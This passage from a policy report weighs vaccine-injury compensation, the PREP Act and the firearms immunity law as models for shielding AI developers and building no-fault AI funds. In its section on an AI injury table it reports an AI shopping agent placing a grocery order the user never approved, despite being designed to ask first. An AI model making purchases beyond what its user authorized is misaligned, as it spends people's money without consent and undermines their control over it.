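| 1989–1999 | 5,033 | 30% | $705,000 |
| 2000–2009 | 2,508 | 36% | $849,000 |
| 2010–2019 | 10,930 | 42% | $467,000 |
| 2020–August 2026 | 8,199 | 78% | $177,000 |

Congress designed the program for children with severe disabilities, but most petitioners are now adults. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) states that adults filed about 94 percent of petitions between June 2024 and November 2025. The program began covering flu vaccine in 2005, and in 2017 the government added shoulder injuries to the Vaccine Injury Table. Adults with a shoulder injury usually have a stronger claim than families had in the 1990s, but they need much less money.

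One group of petitions also partly explains the low share in the 2010s. About 5,000 families had filed petitions claiming that vaccines caused autism. Special masters rejected that claim in every test case, and in 2011 and 2012 the program dismissed 4,342 petitions, nearly a third of all dismissals in its history.

An award doesn't mean that a vaccine caused the injury. Of the 11,050 people who filed from 2006 through 2024 and received compensation, about 59 percent settled without any finding on the cause. HRSA conceded another 36 percent of the cases, and special masters or judges decided the remaining 5 percent. Companies distributed about 5.7 billion doses over the same period, so the fund compensated roughly two people per million doses.

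The program is slower than Congress intended. Special masters were supposed to decide petitions within 240 days, but HRSA says the average petition takes two to three years. More than 3,400 petitions were pending at the end of September 2025, over 400 for each special master, and the office was closing only about 1,300 a year. New petitions had risen by 62 percent in a decade, but the statute caps the number of special masters at eight. An AI fund could avoid this problem if the law let the number of adjudicators grow with the number of claims.

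Lawyers' share of the fund's payments has also grown, from 9 percent in fiscal year 2015 to 31 percent in 2025. This is partly because awards have become smaller, while a small claim can take almost as much legal work as a large one. Even so, the guarantee of payment seems to have kept lawyers available. The fund has made more than 6,300 payments, averaging about $22,000, to lawyers whose clients lost.

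Much of the program's generosity depends on a table of injuries, and one official, the Secretary, can add or remove entries by regulation. In January 2021, at the end of the first Trump administration, the government published a rule removing shoulder injuries, but later withdrew it. Petitions rose from 1,192 in fiscal year 2020 to 2,057 in 2021, perhaps because people rushed to file before the change. The Congressional Research Service notes speculation that the current Secretary may try to add autism. A political appointee could therefore make the fund pay for injuries that vaccines don't cause, though opponents could challenge the change in court.

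### The emergency fund for COVID-19 vaccines

People who believe a COVID-19 vaccine injured them can't use this program and must apply instead to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. Congress created it alongside a much broader liability shield, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (PREP Act). In an emergency, the Secretary can issue a declaration that protects everyone who makes, distributes or gives a listed drug, vaccine or device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2*, the only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which is harder to prove than recklessness.

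The two funds treat claimants very differently:

| | Vaccine Injury Compensation Program | Countermeasures fund |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file | Three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Who decides | A special master, with appeals to federal courts | Health department staff, with no appeal to a court |
| Proof | More likely than not, or a presumption from the table | "Compelling, reliable, valid" medical and scientific evidence, or a table |
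| Lawyers' fees | Paid even in many losing cases | Not paid |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Not paid |
| Decided claims found eligible | 50% since 1988 | 1.5% for COVID-19 |

As of June 1, 2026, people had filed 14,152 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that the fund had decided 7,407 of these claims, found 109 eligible and paid 60. The other 6,745 claims were still pending.

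Weak medical evidence explains only a fifth of the denials, so the low rate of awards doesn't by itself show that most of these people had unrelated illnesses. The fund rejected 2,944 claims because the applicant hadn't sent the required medical records, and 2,633 because the applicant missed the one-year deadline. Lawyers could have helped with both problems, and a three-year deadline would have saved some of the late claims. But even among the claims it judged on the evidence, the fund found only about 7 percent eligible.

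On June 30, 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it would end the declarations that allow emergency sales of COVID-19 products without full approval, but it left this arrangement in place. ASHE's *HHS to end emergency authorization for COVID-19 drugs, medical devices* gives the end dates as December 26, 2026 for devices and June 29, 2027 for drugs and biological products, which include vaccines. The immunity comes from a separate declaration, which HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended to December 31, 2029. A product that never gets full approval may lose its protection for use after its emergency authorization ends, but approved vaccines should keep theirs.

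HHS still uses the PREP Act for new threats. In May 2026, it issued a declaration for products against Andes virus, a South American hantavirus that can spread between people (HHS, 2026).

An AI bill could therefore create a no-fault fund and still leave almost everyone injured unpaid. The deadline, the standard of proof, the right to appeal and the payment of lawyers matter as much as whether the fund exists.

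### The size of an AI disaster

The Illinois bill SB 3444 would shield developers from claims over disasters that cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A disaster at that threshold would cost as much as 2,300 average awards from the vaccine fund, or about 5,700 at the average size since 2020. Everything the fund has paid since 1988 would cover five disasters of that size.

The yearly flow of money is a bigger problem than the total. The fund paid out $207 million in fiscal year 2025. At 75 cents a dose, the vaccine tax brings in at least $220 million in an average year, and somewhat more because the many doses that protect against several diseases are taxed at a higher rate. A single billion-dollar claim would equal more than four years of payments at the 2025 rate.

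The vaccine fund can work with such a small tax because serious injuries are rare and mostly unconnected. One person's reaction to a flu shot doesn't make the next person's more likely, so the number of claims is fairly predictable from year to year. AI failures can be connected, because millions of people may use the same model. If an agent has a flaw that lets criminals take over its users' bank accounts, thousands of users could lose money in one afternoon. An AI fund would therefore need large reserves, insurance of its own, or permission to borrow from the government and repay it with later taxes.

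Legislators could make the fund cheaper by capping payments, but victims would then bear more of the loss. Under the vaccine program's death benefit, a disaster that killed 100 people would cost the fund only $25 million in benefits. The Illinois bill puts 100 deaths in the same category as $1 billion in property damage.

### What an AI injury table would need

Iskandar Haykel of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation considers no-fault funds for AI agents in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025). The stick is tort liability, the carrot is a safe harbor, and the net is a no-fault fund. Haykel's main argument for the fund is speed. A victim wouldn't have to work out which company in a long supply chain made the mistake, or whether better safeguards would have prevented it. The fund would only need to verify that the harm occurred and fell into a covered category.

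The vaccine program's record suggests that proving causation is the hard step. Petitioners don't have to prove fault, yet they wait two to three years, partly because the two sides argue over whether the vaccine caused the injury. An AI fund would also need some way to decide which losses AI caused, because paying for every loss that followed the use of AI would mean paying for ordinary bad luck.

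Causation can be presumed for injuries on the vaccine table because the relevant facts are easy to establish. A medical record shows which vaccine a person received and when. A doctor can diagnose the injury, and researchers can compare how often it occurs in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. An AI table would need equivalents: a reliable record of what the model did, a definition of each injury, and data on how often the same injury happens without AI. Someone would also have to update the table often. Flu vaccine has been in use for decades, but developers replace their models within months, and a new version may fail in new ways.

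Some kinds of harm would fit much better than others:

| Harm | Evidence that could trigger a presumption | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An agent spends a user's money without permission | The agent's log shows a payment that the user never approved | Users may regret a purchase and deny approving it |
| An agent breaks into another company's systems | The developer's records match the attack | The developer holds the records and may not disclose them |
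| A criminal uses a model to write a computer worm | Saved conversations contain the worm's code | The criminal may have used several models, or one that keeps no records |
| A chatbot user dies by suicide | Conversations encouraged self-harm shortly before the death | Many suicides have other causes, and timing alone can't separate them |

Unauthorized payments are the easiest case for a fund. In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator bought a reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43. The reporter had given it access to his grocery account but had not approved the order, and OpenAI had designed it to ask before making purchases. A fund could settle a claim like this from the log in minutes. Haykel suggests starting with a pilot program that would cover unauthorized transactions above a minimum amount made by financial agents.

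The worm is a much harder case, and closer to what worries legislators. A hospital whose computers fail may know only that it was attacked. Even if investigators recover the code, they may be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote it, or whether the criminal could have carried out the attack without AI. A presumption that AI helped with every sophisticated attack would make developers pay for ordinary crime. Without that presumption, the hospital would have as much trouble proving AI's role as it does in court.

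The suicide case resembles the DTP claims. The original table treated the timing of a child's seizures as evidence that the vaccine had caused them. Before the government removed seizure disorders from the table for that vaccine, the program had paid some families whose children would probably have become ill anyway. Legislators might accept such errors in order to help people quickly, but they should expect more of them with AI, at least until there are better data.

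Haykel also identifies missing data as a major obstacle, because nobody can set sensible contributions or payments without it. Haykel proposes a federal program for reporting AI incidents. If developers could choose whether to join the fund, the safest ones might stay out to avoid subsidizing their rivals. The fund would then have to charge the remaining companies more or pay victims less. Compulsory membership would prevent this, but charging every member the same amount would still reduce deterrence.

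Combining a fund with lawsuits could restore some deterrence. No-fault car insurance, which twelve states use, pays for smaller injuries automatically but allows lawsuits over severe ones. A similar scheme for AI would use the fund to cover small losses, such as the $31 egg order, and allow lawsuits over severe harm, such as a crippled hospital. The threshold in the Illinois bill does the opposite by barring most suits over the largest disasters.

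The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the company responsible can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from that company. An AI fund built this way could pay the hospital within weeks and spend the next few years finding out which developer, if any, should repay it. The government could also demand a developer's records more easily than the hospital could. A developer could repay no more than it owned, so taxpayers or other developers would still have to cover the largest disasters. And the fund could recover nothing if the same bill made the developer immune from every claim, so the drafter would have to exempt the fund's lawsuits from the shield.

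## Whether vaccines became less safe after makers were shielded

If lawsuits had been making vaccines safer, the shield should have had a detectable effect. Newer vaccines might cause more injuries than older ones, or manufacturers might take longer to replace a vaccine once a safer design existed. Either change is hard to check for because the federal government expanded its own safety monitoring at about the same time.

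### What regulators do in place of lawsuits

The clinical trials the FDA requires before approving a vaccine typically have between several hundred and tens of thousands of people in each group, according to *The Complementary Components of the U.S. Vaccine Safety Monitoring System* (Morris, 2025). That is enough to find common side effects but not rare ones. Suppose an illness normally affects 1 person in 10,000 during the trial. With 20,000 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect an increase only if the vaccine multiplied the risk by more than seven. To reliably detect a doubling, they would need over 250,000 people in each group.

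After approval, the FDA can require a manufacturer to submit samples and test results from each batch before the manufacturer sells it. The government can sometimes be sued over the batches it releases. In 1988, the Supreme Court let the family of a baby who developed polio from the oral vaccine sue over the allegation that the batch's release broke the government's own safety rules.

Rare side effects may appear only after millions of people have received a vaccine. Since 1990, the government has collected reports of them in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Manufacturers must report any adverse event they learn of, health workers must report certain events, and anyone else may report. These reports partly replace discovery in a lawsuit, but they don't give regulators a company's internal emails about a safer design.

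A report to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) doesn't show that the vaccine caused the illness. To test that, researchers can use the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links the medical records of more than 10 million members of nine health care organizations. They might compare how often people fall ill in the first six weeks after a shot with how often the same people fall ill in later weeks. Because each person is compared only with themselves, lasting differences between people can't distort the result. These records and VAERS both helped establish that the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, mainly in young men. The FDA added a warning in June 2021, about six months after the first of these vaccines came into use.

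The heaviest penalty is commercial, because a company that loses its recommendation from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) loses most of its market. The CDC usually follows the advice of an outside committee, and its recommendation brings insurance coverage and government purchases of the vaccine for about half of American children. In the worked example of an AI developer, fear of losing business could replace liability only if the loss was enormous, as it can be for a vaccine maker.

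### The whooping-cough vaccine

The old DTP vaccine contained whole killed whooping-cough bacteria. An acellular vaccine contains only a few purified parts of the bacteria and causes fewer reactions.

Japan suspended whole-cell vaccination in 1975 after two babies died, and whooping cough returned, with about 13,000 cases and 41 deaths in 1979. Government scientists there had been working on an acellular vaccine, and Japan switched to it in 1981. In the United States, the FDA approved an acellular vaccine for the fourth and fifth doses in December 1991 and for babies in July 1996. The CDC's committee preferred it for every dose from 1997, sixteen years after Japan's switch. The liability shield was in force for roughly the second half of those sixteen years.

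American manufacturers did not lead the change. Parents who blamed DTP for their children's disabilities had campaigned for a safer vaccine since 1982. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, paid for large trials in Italy and Sweden. The first two acellular vaccines on the American market used whooping-cough components from Japanese companies. The compensation fund's tax gave manufacturers no incentive to switch, because it was the same for the old and new designs.

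Doubts about how well acellular vaccines worked also contributed to the delay. A Swedish trial in 1986 and 1987 had found that two Japanese acellular vaccines protected babies less well than expected. The Italian trial resolved much of this doubt in the mid-1990s, when two newer acellular vaccines prevented about 84 percent of cases and an American whole-cell vaccine prevented only 36 percent.

The switch to the acellular vaccine made vaccination safer. In Canada, which switched in 1997 and 1998, hospital admissions for fever seizures after whooping-cough vaccination fell by 79 percent. But its protection fades faster than doctors had hoped. The United States recorded over 48,000 cases of whooping cough in 2012, the most since 1955. Justice Scalia had this kind of trade-off in mind when he doubted that juries could judge a vaccine's design.

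### The polio vaccine

The oral polio vaccine contained a weakened live virus. About one in every 2.4 million doses paralyzed the child or someone in close contact with the child. The injected vaccine contains killed virus and cannot cause polio.

Polio stopped spreading naturally in the United States in 1979. After that, nearly everyone who caught paralytic polio in the country got it from the oral vaccine, which paralyzed about eight people a year and about 150 in total by 2000. An injected vaccine had existed since 1955, and the FDA approved a stronger version in 1987. The CDC's committee nevertheless kept recommending the oral vaccine because it was cheap, easy to give and better at stopping the virus from spreading. In 1997, the committee finally advised doctors to start with two injected doses, and it later advised them to use only the injected vaccine from 2000.

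John Salamone, whose infant son developed polio from the oral vaccine in 1990, organized other parents and pressed the committee to change its advice. The case for switching also grew stronger as polio declined in other countries, because an outbreak from abroad became less likely. Federal researchers estimated that switching would cost about $3 million for each case of paralysis it prevented. Lederle, the only American supplier of the oral vaccine, had little reason to hurry, because the fund compensated the families and the switch would end Lederle's sales of the vaccine.

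The shield is hard to blame for this delay, because lawsuits hadn't brought about the switch before it existed. Families had been suing over the oral vaccine since before the 1974 decision that alarmed manufacturers, and Lederle was still selling it when Congress passed the shield twelve years later. Many of those suits concerned warnings, which a company could fix by improving its leaflet. The government also recommended the oral vaccine, which made it harder to persuade a court that the company was wrong to sell it. More years of lawsuits might have led Lederle to switch, but the twelve years before the shield give little reason to expect it.

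### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea, and in the 1990s it put more than 50,000 American children in the hospital each year. The FDA approved RotaShield, the first vaccine against it, in August 1998. Some vaccinated babies then developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another.

In Senate testimony, Jablonowski reported that the trials had found 5 cases of the condition among 10,054 vaccinated babies and 1 among 4,633 who received a placebo. The vaccinated group's rate was about twice as high, but with so few cases, chance could easily explain the difference. The label listed the condition as a possible side effect, so monitors knew to look for it.

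By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports. The CDC asked doctors to stop using the vaccine on July 16, less than a year after its approval. The manufacturer withdrew it in October, and the committee withdrew its recommendation a week later. Investigators in several states found that the risk was 20 to 30 times higher than normal in the two weeks after the first dose. The vaccine caused the blockage in about one in 10,000 vaccinated babies.

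No lawsuit could have worked this quickly. A family would have had to find a lawyer and prove that the vaccine caused a condition that some babies develop anyway. The CDC could act on a probable danger while researchers were still confirming it.

The next manufacturers ran far larger trials. Merck tested its rotavirus vaccine on about 70,000 babies before the FDA approved it in 2006, and GlaxoSmithKline tested a rival on more than 60,000. Neither had to fear American design claims over a covered vaccine, but both needed the FDA's approval and doctors' confidence. This is the best evidence in the vaccine record that a regulator can get shielded companies to take expensive precautions. But the improvement came only after RotaShield had injured babies, and the caution left American children without a rotavirus vaccine for more than six years, while the disease was killing hundreds of thousands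 of children a year in poorer countries.

### Comparing reports for older and newer vaccines

The main statistical evidence that the shield made vaccines more dangerous comes from the economist Gayle DeLong. *Is “Delitigation” Associated with a Change in Product Safety?* (DeLong, 2017) found significantly more adverse events with vaccines the FDA licensed after the shield than with those it licensed while families could still sue. An earlier version, *Is de-litigation associated with a change in product safety?* (DeLong, 2013), compared 8 older vaccines with 21 newer ones and found that the newer ones had twice as many adverse events per person covered.

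The published article used national and state data and Oaxaca decomposition, which divides the gap between two groups into a part that measured differences explain and a part that they don't. DeLong concluded that the change in policy probably caused the gap. But the unexplained part also includes the effects of everything DeLong didn't measure, which could be large in vaccine reports.

People do not report side effects consistently. Morris cites research that compared VAERS with medical records and found that VAERS captured 13 to 76 percent of Guillain-Barré syndrome cases, depending on the vaccine. If two vaccines caused the syndrome equally often, one could have almost six times as many reports as the other. DeLong's twofold difference is well within that range. New vaccines also attract more attention, which tends to increase reporting.

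Babies also began receiving more vaccines at each scheduled visit, so a single report of a fever could list several of them. And different vaccines go to different people. Teenagers often faint after injections, so a vaccine for teenagers will have more reports of fainting than one for babies, even if both are equally safe.

VAERS didn't exist until 1990, so it contains no reports from before the shield. A study that relies on it can compare older and newer vaccines, but it can't show how often the older ones caused reported problems before the shield.

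Philipson and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite result with VAERS, finding a lower average rate for newer vaccines, though the difference could have been chance. Their rates can also be misleading. Trials had shown that reactions were less common with the acellular vaccine than with the old DTP vaccine, but Philipson and colleagues counted 8.43 reports per 100,000 doses for the acellular vaccine and 4.35 for the old one. Part of the error probably comes from their estimate of doses, because their total for DTP is so large that it seems to include years after doctors had stopped using the vaccine.

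If this method ranks the safer whooping-cough vaccine as the more dangerous one, it can't reliably show how the shield affected vaccine safety in general. This objection applies equally to both Philipson and colleagues' reassuring result and DeLong's alarming one.

*Can ‘delitigation’ transform an industry?* (DeLong, 2018) found that a vaccine maker's share price rose more when it won a license for a new vaccine after the shield than before it. That fits the theory that the shield let companies take more risks, but it would also happen if their vaccines were just as safe and they expected smaller legal bills.

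### What the large safety reviews found

Reviews of medical studies give better evidence about how safe the vaccines are. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government, examined 158 possible links between a vaccine and a health problem. It found convincing evidence that the vaccine could cause the problem in 14 cases, including severe allergic reactions and fever seizures, and weaker evidence in 4 more. The evidence pointed against a link in 5 cases, including autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and was insufficient to decide the other 135.

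A 2014 review for the government's health research agency, updated in 2021, concluded that vaccines in routine use have some serious side effects but that these are extremely rare. A 2013 Institute of Medicine report found no evidence that the childhood schedule was unsafe, but noted that few studies had looked at the schedule as a whole.

These findings make it unlikely that the shield led to a large, hidden increase in common or severe injuries, but they can't exclude a small one. They also don't show whether vaccines were as safe as they could have been. The reviewers asked whether a vaccine causes a particular illness, while a jury in a design case would ask whether the company could have made a safer vaccine. The oral polio vaccine, for example, was extremely safe for any one child, but a safer alternative existed.

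### The duty to make vaccines safer

Congress anticipated this problem in 1986. The Vaccine Act requires the health secretary to promote the development of childhood vaccines with fewer and less serious side effects than those already on the market. It also created a task force, led by the NIH director, to recommend how to do this, and requires the secretary to report to Congress every two years.

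The task force disbanded in 1998. According to TechTarget's *HHS restores defunct task force on childhood vaccine safety*, other federal committees then took the lead on vaccine safety. In 2018, the Informed Consent Action Network, a group critical of vaccines, sued for copies of the reports to Congress, and the health department said its search had found none.

The lapse doesn't seem to have stopped the government from monitoring vaccines. The RotaShield withdrawal and the final switch to injected polio vaccine both came after 1998. But monitoring finds vaccines that are more dangerous than expected, while the task force was supposed to look for improvements to vaccines that were already acceptable. Lawsuits over design might also have given companies a reason to look for such improvements, but for 27 years the country had neither those lawsuits nor the task force.

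HHS announced on August 14, 2025 that it was reviving the task force, with a first report to Congress due within two years. Karmactive notes that the announcement followed a lawsuit accusing the government of violating the Vaccine Act. Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. used to lead, paid for the suit.

The act lets any citizen sue the secretary for neglecting a duty, yet secretaries neglected this one for a generation. An AI bill that shields developers and tells an agency to promote safer models could fail in the same way. Its drafters could avoid this by making the shield expire if the agency stops reporting, which would give the industry a reason to insist on the reports.

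### Distrust and the campaign for repeal

Opponents of the shield often treat it as evidence that vaccines are dangerous. The Vaccine Safety Research Foundation's petition *Repeal the 1986 Vaccine Injury Law* (2026) states that "no product that is truly safe should require blanket legal immunity."

The lawyer Aaron Siri, whose firm represents people who believe vaccines injured them, made a more detailed version of the argument in testimony to a Senate subcommittee (Siri, 2025). He argued that drug companies run long trials with placebos because they will have to pay if a drug turns out to be harmful, and that the 1986 law removed this reason for vaccines. He contrasted Pfizer's Lipitor, which was monitored for safety for 4.9 years, with Merck's hepatitis B vaccine, which was monitored for five days after injection in a trial of 147 infants and children.

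The hepatitis B example does not support his explanation. The FDA first licensed that vaccine in July 1986, four months before President Reagan signed the Vaccine Act. Siri also says that DTP, which is decades older than the shield, was licensed without a placebo-controlled trial. If short trials and missing placebos were already common when companies could be sued, the shield can't be their main cause. Vaccine trials can also be shorter because babies receive only a few doses and most known side effects appear within weeks, while patients take Lipitor every day for years. When an effective vaccine already exists, giving babies a placebo would leave them unprotected against the disease. The American Academy of Pediatrics says that childhood vaccines go through trials with placebos or other comparison groups, and that monitoring continues after approval.

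As for the petition's argument, Dorit Reiss, a law professor, points out in CIDRAP's *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation* that no medical treatment is completely safe. The DTP suits showed that a company can also face ruinous claims over injuries its product didn't cause. We therefore can't tell from a company's request for immunity whether it deserves to lose the lawsuits it fears.

Siri is more persuasive about conflicts of interest. The health department promotes vaccination, monitors vaccine safety and is the defendant when people file for compensation, so evidence of a side effect can make it lose cases. Siri notes that the government separates these roles elsewhere, for example by having one agency promote nuclear power and another regulate its safety. An AI fund would be easier to trust if the agency that investigated failures didn't also have to defend against claims over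 them.

It is unclear how much the shield itself has damaged trust. The share of kindergartners with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell from about 95 percent in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5 percent in 2024–25, but the shield had been in place for more than thirty years by then. The pandemic, vaccine mandates and false claims about vaccines are more likely causes of the decline. Still, the shield gives people who already distrust vaccine makers a simple argument that takes a long time to answer.

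That argument has reached Congress. Representative Paul Gosar of Arizona introduced the *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* in the U.S. House in 2025 with 28 cosponsors, all Republicans. Senators Rand Paul and Mike Lee introduced a Senate version on February 17, 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield* (2026), the bill would let people sue without first going through the compensation program and would end the separate immunity for COVID-19 vaccines. Lee argues that the current system violates the right to a jury trial.

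Public health experts warned that repeal could reduce the supply of vaccines. A spokesman for PhRMA, the drug industry's trade group, called the program a vital safeguard but said it "doesn't shield manufacturers from liability." That is misleading, because injured people can sue only over manufacturing and warnings. If the program provided no shield, the industry would have less to fear from repeal. Reiss prefers a bipartisan House bill that would keep the shield but add special masters, raise the payment caps and move COVID-19 claims into the main vaccine fund.

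### Kennedy's initiative and the strength of the regulator

In October 2026, Kennedy began a department-wide effort to study and record health problems after vaccination. Aboulenein (2026), in *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, reports that the NIH opened a clinic on October 5 to treat and study people who report such problems. The government also proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries to VAERS. It plans to update VAERS and require electronic health records to capture adverse events.

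Some of this could improve safety monitoring. Morris also suggests automatic reporting from health records, because it would miss fewer cases and depend less on publicity. But paying doctors for reports would probably produce more of them even if vaccines stayed just as safe, so an increase in reported injuries over earlier years might have nothing to do with the vaccines.

Many public health experts doubt Kennedy's motives. He founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office, and in his first year he dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine committee. In March 2026, a federal court found that he and his department had broken the law in remaking the committee, and its order has kept the committee from meeting to make recommendations. Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* reports that Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine center until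 2025, has said he left partly because he tried to stop Kennedy from getting unrestricted access to VAERS.

The committee that ended the use of oral polio vaccine therefore can't currently end the use of another vaccine, although the FDA could still suspend a license. By barring design claims, Congress made vaccine safety depend more on a few federal bodies, which one secretary has been able to disrupt. Judges and juries are slower and less expert than those bodies, but no official can dismiss all of them.

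There is little evidence that vaccines became more dangerous after 1988. The whooping-cough and polio vaccines became safer, and the trials for new rotavirus vaccines became much larger. Shavell's model predicts this when a regulator already demands more than liability would. Nobody can tell from these cases whether design lawsuits would have brought the safer vaccines sooner, since no similar group of American manufacturers stayed fully liable. Manufacturers also still faced some legal threat, because they sell many of the same vaccines in Europe, where patients can bring claims over defective products.

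The vaccine record supports only the claim that a liability shield may do little harm to safety if a regulator can refuse approval, monitor millions of users and take away most of a company's sales within days. No American regulator has those powers over frontier AI developers.

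## Barring suits without a fund: the firearms immunity law and its exceptions

PLCAA has no fund like the vaccine program's, so a shooting victim can usually get compensation from the gun's maker or seller only through one of the act's six exceptions. Most of the litigation concerns the predicate exception, which covers knowing violations of laws on selling or marketing guns. Congress gave examples of such violations but no complete list of the laws that count, and courts and state legislatures have been arguing ever since over which others do.

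### Who gets protection, and from what

The act protects licensed gun companies, their trade associations and businesses that sell ammunition. The definitions in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 7903* of the U.S. Code cover guns, ammunition and the component parts of either.

If a man buys a rifle from a licensed shop and wounds a cashier with it while robbing a bank, PLCAA bars the cashier from suing the manufacturer for failing to supervise its dealers, because the injury resulted from "the criminal or unlawful misuse" of the rifle. The bar applies even if no court has convicted the robber. Misuse is unlawful if it violates any statute, ordinance or regulation on the use of the product, so breaking a town's rule against firing guns outdoors would be enough.

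The law bars suits by governments as well as individuals, including cities, which had brought many of the suits before 2005. It also rules out almost every remedy, including damages, fines, penalties and court orders, even an order that would only make a company change how it sells guns in the future.

Plaintiffs can argue for a narrower shield because the law's statement of purpose and its bar on suits are worded differently. Congress wrote that the purpose was to stop suits over harm "solely caused" by other people's misuse, but the bar covers any harm "resulting from" that misuse. The cashier would argue that the manufacturer's carelessness was also a cause. Courts have generally applied the broader wording, so a drafter who wants to protect only blameless companies should put "solely" in the bar itself.

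The six exceptions allow these suits:

| Exception | Example |
|---|---|
| A court has convicted the supplier of transferring a gun for use in a violent or drug crime | A dealer goes to prison for selling a pistol to a man who had described the robbery he was planning, and the cashier he shot sues the dealer |
| Negligent entrustment or negligence per se by a seller | A shop sells a rifle to a drunk customer who is threatening his wife, and he shoots her |
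| Knowing violation of a law on selling or marketing guns (the predicate exception) | A dealer writes a false name in its records to hide the real buyer, who then shoots someone |
| Breach of contract or warranty | Protesters whom police hit with rubber bullets sue the manufacturer for breaking an implied promise about the product |
| A defect in design or manufacture | A pistol goes off when its owner drops it, and the bullet hits a neighbor |
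| Enforcement of federal gun laws by the US attorney general | The attorney general takes a dealer to court for skipping background checks |

The rubber-bullet example comes from a 2023 Texas ruling. Everytown Law's *Other Exceptions*, part of the gun-control group's guide for litigators, lists the ruling as a key case.

Negligent entrustment means supplying something dangerous to someone the supplier should know is likely to misuse it. Negligence per se means that breaking a safety law counts as carelessness in itself. Plaintiffs can bring either claim only against a "seller," which the act defines as an importer, a dealer or an ammunition business. A company that only manufactures guns is outside this exception, even though its decisions affect far more guns than any one shop's.

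A victim whose suit fits one of PLCAA's exceptions still has to bring a claim under some other law and prove it, because PLCAA creates no right to sue.

### When the shot itself was a crime

The exception for defects excludes a large class of cases. If a voluntary criminal act made the gun fire, the law treats that act as the sole proximate cause of the injury, meaning the only cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible. Everytown Law's *Product Defect Exception* explains that design and manufacturing claims both fail in such cases.

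The limit also applies to some unintentional shootings. In 2001, a 13-year-old boy in Illinois found his father's service pistol and took out the magazine. He thought the gun was unloaded, but a cartridge was still in the chamber, and he killed a friend when he pulled the trigger. The friend's family argued that a safer pistol would not have fired with the magazine out, or would have shown that it was loaded. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected their claims against Beretta, the manufacturer, in 2009. The boy had not meant to shoot anyone, but he had meant to pull the trigger, and a juvenile court had found that he committed involuntary manslaughter.

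In the Bryco Arms case, which predated PLCAA, a jury held a manufacturer liable after its pistol fired as someone tried to unload it. Today the manufacturer would first ask whether the person holding the pistol had committed an offense. That question matters most for features that stop children, thieves and other unauthorized people from firing a gun, because those people are often breaking the law when they fire it.

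Victims whose claims PLCAA bars receive nothing in exchange. They can sue the shooter, who may be dead, in prison or without money. They can also apply to their state's crime victim program, but those programs cover only limited expenses and have no connection to PLCAA.

Suing can leave victims' families worse off. After a gunman killed 12 people at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012, the parents of one victim sued the companies that had sold him ammunition and equipment online. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2015 and ordered the parents to pay about $203,000 toward the companies' legal costs. The order rested on a separate Colorado law protecting the gun industry, so the effect of a federal shield can depend on what state shields add to it.

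### Early rulings on which laws count

The predicate exception requires a knowing violation of a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns. That phrase could cover any statute that a court can apply to a gun sale, including a general ban on endangering the public, or only statutes about guns. The broader reading would have allowed many of the suits that Congress was trying to end to proceed.

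New York City tested the exception first. The city had sued gun companies in 2000 for knowingly supplying the illegal market, and it argued that their conduct violated the state's criminal nuisance law. A trial judge agreed that the exception applied. In 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, reversed that decision because the nuisance law failed its test for which statutes count. *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025), a later opinion from the same court, sets out that test. A statute counts if it expressly regulates guns, if courts have already applied it to gun sales, or if it clearly concerns the purchase and sale of guns.

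The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, reached a similar result in 2009. A white supremacist had shot children at a Jewish community center near Los Angeles and killed a postal worker, Joseph Ileto. The victims argued that Glock, which made one of the guns, had violated a statute because California's civil code includes its general negligence and nuisance rules. The court held that Congress had meant to bar such general claims whether or not a state had put them in a code. But it let the victims continue their suit against a Chinese manufacturer that the shield did not cover because it had no federal license.

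Washington, D.C.'s law was about guns but failed for another reason. It made manufacturers of certain assault weapons strictly liable for injuries. The city's highest court held in 2008 that manufacturers couldn't have violated the law because it didn't tell them to do or avoid anything. A legislature that wants to use the exception therefore has to impose a duty, not just declare companies liable.

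Some early courts read the exception narrowly, but Indiana's court of appeals let Gary's suit proceed in 2007, even though the suit rested partly on the state's nuisance statute.

### *Soto v. Bushmaster*

On December 14, 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. He used a Bushmaster rifle that his mother had bought legally. The families of nine victims sued Remington, which owned the Bushmaster brand, and the companies that had distributed and sold the rifle.

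In March 2019, the Connecticut Supreme Court rejected most of the families' claims, including one for negligent entrustment, but voted four to three to let one continue. The families alleged that Remington had advertised the rifle as a weapon for attacking people, and that this violated Connecticut's Unfair Trade Practices Act, a general consumer protection law. The majority held that a law is "applicable" to the marketing of guns if it can be applied to such marketing, even if it also covers other products. States had long regulated advertising that encouraged dangerous or illegal behavior, and the majority doubted that Congress had meant to exempt gun companies. The dissenters would have accepted only laws specific to guns.

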